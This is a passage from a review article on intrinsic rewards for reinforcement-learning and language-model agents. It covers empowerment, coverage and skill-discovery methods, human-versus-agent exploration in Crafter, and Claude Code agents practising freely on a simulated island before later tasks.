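Here $\mathcal{E}_{k+1}$ is the empowerment over $k+1$ steps, $H$ is the length of an episode and $\lambda$ is 0.95. With only the first two terms, a cell in the open scores $2.32 + 0.95 \times 3.70 = 5.84$ bits and a corner scores $1.58 + 0.95 \times 2.58 = 4.04$. Very long horizons add about the same amount to every cell's score, so the differences between cells at shorter horizons still show in the total. The best single horizon depended on the environment, while the value of $\lambda$ made little difference.

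The benefit of practice depended on the learning algorithm. After practice, REINFORCE, a simple method that learns from whole episodes, needed clearly less experience to find each goal than when it started from nothing. The gap was smaller for an actor-critic method, which also learns to estimate returns. Practice helped DQN, which learns the value of each action, learn faster and reach better final scores, though Schneider and colleagues describe the difference as comparatively minor. PPO, a more advanced actor-critic method, showed no clear gain and no harm. Schneider and colleagues suggest that empowerment steadies learning much as techniques already included in better algorithms do. That fits Sorg and colleagues' finding that their worm-eating bird needed an extra reward only when its planning was weak.

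Schneider and colleagues also compared two ways to practise control. One agent learned to go to cells with high empowerment. The other acted in each cell to exert the most control from there, which is close to the best starting point under Eysenbach and colleagues' worst-case theorem. Both beat an agent without practice, but the first learned its tasks faster than the second.

These experiments contain no agent that practised for coverage, so they don't show that practising for control is better. The results also have a simple explanation that has little to do with control in general. The cells with the most empowerment tend to be central, as in Klyubin and colleagues' maze, so an agent that already heads for them has a shorter way to go to a random goal. Finally, the program calculated the empowerment of every cell from the true rules of the grid. Nobody can do that for a walking body, and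 Schneider and colleagues leave estimating it at scale to future work.

### Starting from somewhere else

Recent skill-discovery methods return to complicated bodies, but they keep the skills fixed after practice and train a second policy, the controller, to choose a skill at regular intervals. This is closer to how a household robot would use its skills.

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested three methods in this way in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*. METRA rewards each skill for taking the body far in that skill's own direction through a learned space. CSF, from *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024), returns to mutual information and combines a contrastive classifier with predictions of what the agent will encounter later. GenDa, their own method, builds on METRA.

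The later task was to reach a goal, with a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before. The controller had 20,000 steps to learn it. In the easiest version, the body started where it had always started during practice. In the others, it started at a random place or had to get through a maze. The table shows how often each method reached the goal, averaged over four runs.

| Body and task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
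|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 35% | 52% | 83% |
| Humanoid, random start | 8% | 4% | 68% |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 1% | 0% | 41% |
| Four-legged body, usual start | 50% | 81% | 78% |
| Four-legged body, random start | 1% | 4% | 35% |
| Four-legged body, hard maze | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Dog, usual start | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Dog, random start | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Fish, usual start | 0% | 0% | 79% |

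A four-legged body trained with METRA reached the goal 81% of the time from its usual starting point and 4% of the time from a random one. It had always started at the same spot during practice, and its policy received its coordinates as input. The policy had learned leg movements tied to each place on the floor, so a skill that took the body north from the usual start could take it somewhere else from a few metres away. A household robot with the same limitation might be able to carry a cup from one worktop but not from another.

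GenDa hides this kind of information from the policy. METRA's learned space, $\phi(s)$, mostly records where the body is, because getting from place to place takes many steps. GenDa trains an encoder to produce a second description, $\ell$, by maximising

$$I(\ell;s) - I(\ell;\phi(s))$$

The description should therefore include as much of the state as possible except what $\phi$ already covers, which leaves mainly the body's posture. The policy takes only $\ell$ and the skill as input.

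GenDa also corrects the labels on old experience. Suppose that early in practice, the agent followed skill A and wandered north, and that skill A later comes to mean east. The stored attempt now teaches the agent that going north is a way to go east. GenDa relabels each stored attempt with the direction in which it actually went, according to the current space:

$$z = \frac{\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)}{\|\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\|}$$

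Here $s_0$ and $s_T$ are the first and last states of the attempt. The agent could satisfy this rule by giving every attempt the same direction, so another term in the training objective keeps the directions spread out. Without relabelling, the agent was slow to learn any meaningful skills with the four-legged body.

Park and colleagues didn't include an agent with no earlier practice, so the table compares forms of practice and doesn't measure transfer. Such an agent would probably have scored close to zero, because it would have had to learn both to walk and to find the goal in 20,000 steps. Some results also varied widely between runs. CSF's 35% for the humanoid, for example, has a reported spread of 34 points. GenDa's lead was smaller with camera images, where its four-legged body reached the goal 64% of the time from the usual start, compared with 60% for METRA.

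The tasks again all require moving from one place to another, which a reward for distance encourages. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their objective favours large movements and hinders the small, precise ones needed to handle objects.

### Building what nobody practised

Block-building is a harder test of whether skills generalise. *BuilderBench* (2025) combines a fast simulator with a large set of building tasks, and can test agents trained from scratch as well as models that use vision or language. Its designers chose blocks because a few of them can make far more structures than any agent could practise. Nine different cubes, for example, can make 362,880 different towers, so an agent that has practised a thousand has seen less than 0.3% of them. It can build the others only if it has learned something about stacking in general.

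A test like this should also distinguish between the rewards better than a running test does. An agent can produce many arrangements of cubes by scattering them, and a classifier can tell those arrangements apart, but scattering is little help in building a tower. The agents in *Scaling Empowered Agents* learned to knock three of these cubes about but were never given a tower to build, so we don't know how much their practice would have helped.

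### Control, coverage or more data?

Sheer quantity of experience is the weakest of the three explanations. With more practice, APT's four-legged body rose from 34% to 78%, but its arm fell from 71% to 45%. GenDa's humanoid also had mixed results. When it practised for 10 million steps instead of 2 million, its success in the hard maze rose from 14% to 41%, but its success from random starts went from 77% to 68%, a difference within the spread between runs. More experience helps if it contains something the agent lacked and needed for the task.

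Variety explains more of the results. Coverage rewards gave the most reliable gains in the 2021 benchmark, and CIC, which overtook them, also used a coverage reward. But wide coverage isn't enough either. When Park and colleagues removed GenDa's encoder, the four-legged body still covered a lot of ground during practice, but it struggled from random starts because it hadn't learned anything it could use in a new place.

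Control has the weakest record as a reward, but it has worked better as a way to organise experience. Adding a skill reward to coverage improved APS's results after 100,000 steps but worsened them after 2 million, and adding one to CIC lowered its score. However, CIC needed its skills to distinguish real variety from trivial variety, and a controller can learn to cross a maze in 20,000 steps only if it has reliable skills to call. The most plausible reading is that control lets an agent reuse the useful movements it finds through coverage.

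These tests may favor coverage, though, because a body that reaches many different states will already have practiced the walking, jumping and stretching that they measure. In a kitchen, a robot could reach many different states by emptying every cupboard onto the floor, without learning to handle objects carefully. A fairer comparison would give three agents the same learning algorithm and amount of practice, reward one for coverage, one for control and one for learning progress, and then test them on tasks that need care with objects. A fourth agent that learned its skills from recordings of the coverage agent would show whether the reward matters once the experience is the same.

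## Tests in open worlds: people, trained agents and language-model agents

A simulated walker can do only a few kinds of thing, so tests on it can't show how well a reward would work for choosing among many activities. Open-world games such as Crafter offer more choice. Some activities in these games make many others possible, as making a pickaxe does for mining, but the player can't see from the screen which ones do.

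In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) let children, adults and trained agents explore this game without a goal. The 26 children were 8 to 12 years old, and the 24 adults came from a university campus. Both groups could play for up to 20 minutes and stop at any time. A short video showed them what the buttons did, but they saw no score.

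The researchers also trained 13 agents with each of three rewards, for a million steps per agent. The first, NovelD, is a novelty reward that is highest when an agent crosses from familiar situations into unfamiliar ones. The second, APT, is the coverage reward from the previous section. The third was a task reward, which gave 1 the first time in each episode that the agent reached one of the game's achievements, plus a small reward for gaining health and a small penalty for losing it. As a baseline, other agents chose actions at random.

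Four of the researchers' five scores measured achievements: the average per episode, the total over all episodes, how completely a player worked through the easier ones first, and how far along a chain of prerequisites the player got. The fifth was the share of the map the player visited.

### Adults got furthest

Adults beat both kinds of intrinsically rewarded agent on all five scores, and beat the children on all but breadth. The NovelD agents did about as well as the children, except that they saw less of the map. The APT agents did worse than the children on everything but breadth. Agents with the task reward matched the adults on achievements per episode.

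Each agent had a million steps to learn, while a person who played for the full 20 minutes had about 6,000, because the game ran at about five steps a second. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) reported in a preprint of the study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, that agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar scores.

The agents with the task reward found many more achievements than those with only intrinsic rewards, although all the trained agents used the same learning algorithm for the same number of steps. So the intrinsic rewards were limiting the other agents. The comparison favors the task reward, though, because writing that reward requires a list of achievements, and the researchers scored the agents on the same list.

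APT rewards variety, yet its agents visited a less varied set of situations than the other trained agents, as the researchers measured it. They counted two situations as different if the player was facing a different kind of object, was carrying different things, or had just regained some health, food, water or energy. APT worked from the agent's full view, in which two forests also differ if their trees stand in slightly different places. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this led agents to explore meaningless variation. For example, an agent could earn reward by walking past new trees without cutting one down. Coverage gave the most reliable gains in the 2021 benchmark with simulated bodies, but those tests had no scenery to distract the agent.

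### Does control explain progress?

The researchers calculated three quantities from each player's record. Entropy measured how many situations the player visited and how evenly. Information gain measured how often the player tried something new. Trying an action $N$ times in one situation yields a total of $\log_2(1+N)$ bits, so the first try is worth 1 bit, the second 0.58 and the tenth 0.14. The researchers averaged these gains over all the player's actions.

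To measure empowerment, the researchers estimated one-step control in each situation from what had happened when the player tried different actions there. A player at a crafting table with enough wood for a pickaxe or a sword has more control than one facing a tree. The researchers then added up these estimates across all situations.

Adults who reached more achievements had higher entropy, empowerment and information gain. Among children, the total number of achievements correlated with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain. A child can gain a lot of information by trying every button everywhere, even though most buttons do nothing in most places. The preprint found no consistent link with information gain in either group, so the information-gain result seems to depend on the details of the analysis.

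These are only correlations, and the definitions would produce some correlation even if no player cared about control. Many achievements change the player's inventory. Making a pickaxe, for example, creates new situations, and each one can add to total empowerment. Longer play has a similar effect because it gives players more time to reach achievements and visit new situations. Adults took more than 2,700 actions on average and children more than 1,300.

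The definitions may also explain why entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety could guide early exploration and control could guide later exploration. But the two curves would have these shapes whatever the player wanted. Suppose a player visits 100 situations equally often, with 1 bit of control in each. The entropy is $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits and the total empowerment is 100 bits. If the number of situations doubles to 200, entropy rises by only 1 bit but total empowerment doubles.

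Training an agent to seek empowerment would be a better test of whether seeking it leads to progress. Lidayan and colleagues did not do this, because computing empowerment at this scale takes a lot of computation. Ji and colleagues trained agents to seek control over the inventory in a faster version of the game, but did not compare the agents with people.

#### An earlier comparison

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, had already measured intrinsic rewards from recordings of agents. The recordings covered more than 2 billion steps by up to seven kinds of agent in three Atari games and a Minecraft wood-chopping task. Some agents had learned from the task reward, some from surprise or novelty, and some from both. One acted at random and one did nothing. The researchers shrank every image to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness to count how often each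 agent saw the same image.

They compared each intrinsic measure with the task reward and with similarity to human players. Similarity was the number of different images that both the agent and the people saw, divided by the number that either saw. If people saw 1,000 different images and an agent saw 3,000, with 500 in common, the similarity would be $500/3{,}500$, or about 14%.

| Intrinsic measure | Correlation with task reward | Correlation with human similarity |
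|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the images seen | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Empowerment | 0.41 | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.41 means empowerment accounts for about 17% of the variation in task reward, so it was a weak guide to success. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on the task reward and one trained only on surprise both had high empowerment but scored poorly. The correlations include the agent that did nothing, which came last on every measure, so they partly reflect the difference between acting and doing nothing.

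The higher correlations with human similarity are weaker evidence than they appear, because wide exploration tends to raise both the intrinsic measures and human similarity. An agent that sees very few images can't share many with people. Matusch and colleagues suggest using intrinsic measures to design agents that behave like people, but they trained none of their agents on empowerment.

### What the players already knew

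People also bring knowledge to Crafter that the trained agents lack. None of the participants had seen the game, but 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft. Lidayan and colleagues report that this experience made little difference to their scores. Ordinary life probably helped more, since a person who sees a tree and an axe can guess what to do with them. The researchers gave the agents labels for objects instead of raw pixels, but a new agent can't infer from the label "tree" that trees contain wood.

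The difference between children and adults also suggests that knowledge matters. Children tried new things at about the same rate as adults but made less progress. Lidayan and colleagues attribute this gap to the children's poorer guesses about what would work. A reward that made the children try more things might not have helped them much.

Some players talked to themselves as they played, and the researchers used a language model to pick out remarks that stated a goal, such as "I need to mine some stuff". Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who devoted more of their remarks to goals reached more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.8. Asking questions showed no such link. The correlation with goals could be a fluke, since there were only ten children and several correlations were tested. Children who were doing well may also have had more goals to talk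 about. If setting goals helps, that would support rewards for progress towards self-set goals over rewards for visiting new states.

### Thirty hours on an island

An agent built on a language model has already learned from much of what people have written about trees, tools and towers. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested what such agents do when nobody gives them a task, and whether doing it prepares them for later tasks. They connected a coding assistant, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island, and ran 13 copies separately for 30 hours each.

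The island has platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent gets a text description of every object and can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. Every hour, the program restored the island and cleared the model's context, leaving the agent only its own files. Two of these were memory files, one for events and the other for knowledge and techniques. The researchers introduced the resets because earlier agents had often fallen into idle loops after a few hours.

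The program never changed the model's weights, so any learning had to come from the files. It also never computed an intrinsic reward, so the experiment tests free practice by a capable model rather than a formula for mastery or control.

The agent also had some guidance in its practice. One of its files contained the text "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." Whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message to carry on with whatever it wanted to do. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the description of a curious character and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. But those agents still had the memory templates, with instructions to record techniques, mistakes and untested hypotheses, which gave them some reason to look for techniques.

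All 13 agents started from the same conditions but spent their time differently. They built towers, climbed platforms, bowled the rock at cubes and arranged cubes into clocks and constellations. They also ran experiments. One agent noticed that a block flew unusually far when thrown during a jump, and guessed that the block inherited the thrower's speed. It predicted that a throw made while falling would not go as high as one from the ground, and a test confirmed this.

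#### Tasks after the practice

The researchers then gave the 13 agents four tasks and an hour to do each one on a fresh island. For comparison, 13 new agents with empty memories did the same tasks. Several tasks involved the Spire, the highest platform on the island.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
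| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire quickly, without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The island has only enough cubes for two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more. Nearly all the experienced agents had discovered this during their 30 hours. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as 8 agents to 2 would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the result is fairly convincing for such a small experiment.

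The practice didn't help agents build taller towers. Two experienced agents did worse than every new one, building towers only four blocks high. Cloos and colleagues suggest that new agents can learn to stack blocks within the hour.

A new agent could sometimes make up for the missing practice in other tasks too. One finished two five-block towers, stopped to explore, and found that throwing the rock produced more cubes. It went on to build five towers. The new agents also got no extra time to match the other group's 30 hours of practice, which would have come to seven and a half hours for each of the four tasks. The table can't show how well they would have done with that time, or whether free practice works better than planned practice.

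#### Deleting what the agents had learned

To find out what caused the gains, the researchers removed specific knowledge from an agent's files, then repeated each task five times with the edited agent and five times with the original.

When one agent lost its notes on making cubes with the rock, its average in the first task fell from six towers to two, and its other three scores stayed the same. When another agent lost its notes on throwing while jumping, it took 19 minutes instead of one to throw a block onto the Spire. But it put more objects on the Spire than before, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable.

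The third deletion helped an agent build taller towers. The researchers deleted its false claim that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead.

These tests are good evidence that the notes caused the changes, because only the notes differed, not the model or the tasks. But the researchers chose the three agents and the notes, so the tests can't show how often an agent's notes help or hurt.

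#### What they practised and what they missed

Twelve of the 13 agents recorded how to reach a platform by jumping and then moving. The other wrote that jumping was useless for climbing, marked this as verified and advised itself not to waste time on it. It never got onto a platform, either in its 30 hours or in the later tasks. The note gave the agent no reason to try again, just as a learning-progress reward of zero gives an agent no reason to return to a locked cupboard.

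That agent spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat. Another spent about half of its 30 hours on sundials, stars and constellations. None of the four tasks required such patterns, so they were mostly false alarms for this set of tasks, though an owner who wanted decorations might have found them useful. A reward for control over the cubes would not have discouraged these patterns either, but a reward for learning progress would have faded in time.

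But a learning-progress reward needs a correct record of success, and an agent can get that record wrong. One agent wrote a program to juggle two blocks, and the program reported ten successful cycles out of ten. The agent recorded a breakthrough. It then tried 50 cycles, which took only 2.4 seconds in total, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The agent realised that it had mostly been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go, and it cancelled the record. A reward based on the original success counts would have given the agent full credit for juggling it hadn't done.

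The set tasks probably make the practice look somewhat more useful than it was, because the researchers designed the island with most of these skills in mind. They also added the rule about the rock to see whether agents would discover it. The throw during a jump is an exception. Six agents found that it sends a block much higher, which the researchers didn't know their simulator allowed. An AI coding assistant had added the rule unasked while writing the simulator's code. This is the best evidence in the study that free practice can find a useful skill that nobody had listed, though more than half the agents missed it.

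### Language models that practise for a reward

Other systems do calculate a mastery reward for a language model. Measuring learning progress takes many attempts when the list of activities is long, and *MAGELLAN* (2025) reduces the number needed by predicting progress. It uses the agent's language model to learn which goals are related, so experience with one goal also changes the estimates for others. For example, if the robot is getting better at pouring water, MAGELLAN can predict that it is also getting better at pouring milk.

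Suppose the kitchen robot's 1,000 activities fall into 20 kinds, and it improves at all activities of one kind together. If the program has learned these groupings, 200 attempts per kind are enough for a first estimate, or 4,000 in total instead of 200,000. Earlier methods either struggled with large sets of goals or needed experts to group them. Using *MAGELLAN*'s predictions, the agent learned to choose its practice well enough to master every goal in a large set.

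The saving depends on grouping the goals correctly. The requests "open the left cupboard" and "open the right cupboard" are worded almost identically, but one cupboard may be locked. If the program relies too much on the wording, it will predict progress on both until it has enough failures to separate them. Even if an agent masters every goal in a set, it may not be able to do a task outside that set. The method selects which goals to practise but doesn't provide a way to get a complete set of goals.

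#### Models that write their own problems

A language model can also invent goals. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained one model both to write programming puzzles and to solve them, and a computer checked the answers by running code. For a puzzle that the model solves in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the reward for writing it is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \\ 1-p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

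*Absolute Zero* gives no reward for a puzzle that the model always or never solves. It gives 0.5 for one that the model solves half the time and 0.9 for one that it solves a tenth of the time. The learnability score, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the solve rate, would be 0.25 and 0.09 for the same two puzzles. The reward in *Absolute Zero* therefore favours the hardest puzzles that the model can sometimes solve, while learnability favours those of medium difficulty, but neither measures whether the model is improving.

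After this training, the model did better on outside tests of mathematics and programming, although nobody had given it practice problems. This transfer to later tasks is more useful to an owner than a higher score on the model's own puzzles. But programming is a favourable case, because running the code largely prevents the model from earning reward for unanswerable questions or false successes like the juggling. The designers also knew that programming was useful before they chose it. A household robot that invented its own recipes would have no comparable program for checking whether the food was good.

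#### Measuring a language model's control

Empowerment has so far been more useful for evaluating language-model agents than for training them. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated how much control agents exerted in language games and while browsing websites, using only records of what the agents did and what happened next. Effective empowerment correlated strongly with task performance.

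This could make low empowerment a useful warning sign when nobody has written a test. An agent that can't work a website's menus will reach few pages and fail to buy a train ticket. But the correlation could break down for an agent trained to seek control, which might spend its time ticking boxes on a search page, like the agent with the 64-setting dial.

### Starting with human knowledge

An intrinsic reward can pick out useful activities more precisely if knowledge of what people find useful has already narrowed the list. In the earlier kitchen example, 50 of 1,000 activities were useful. Suppose an intrinsic reward favours 60% of the useful activities and 10% of the others. It then favours 30 useful activities and 95 useless ones, so its precision is 24%. Now suppose a language model first cuts the list to 150 activities, including 45 of the useful ones. If the reward favours useful and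 useless activities at the same rates as before, it favours 27 useful activities and about 10 useless ones. Precision rises to 72%, while recall over the original 50 useful activities falls only from 60% to 54%.

Most of the improvement comes from shortening the list, which can make a weak reward look good. The agents on the island used no formula and still found several of the techniques they needed.

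The filter also removes five useful activities from the list, and the reward can't bring them back. These are most likely to be activities people have rarely written about, such as using a quirk of one particular oven. The throw during a jump suggests that an agent can find such activities despite its model's prior knowledge, at least if it has time to experiment. But a model can be confidently wrong about a world that only resembles the one its training text describes. One agent explained a long throw of the ring by its aerodynamic shape, although the island has no air resistance. If an agent rules out an activity because of such a mistake, it may never collect the evidence that would correct it.

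An agent may also know about useful activities without practising them. Cloos and colleagues ran five agents with GPT-5.5 and five with Kimi K2.6, using the same instructions about curiosity. These models must also have read about towers and climbing, but their agents tried a much narrower range of activities than the Opus 4.7 agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and as a group they spent more of their time resting or editing their files. An explicit reward for progress might help agents like these more than the Opus agents, which kept finding things to do without one.
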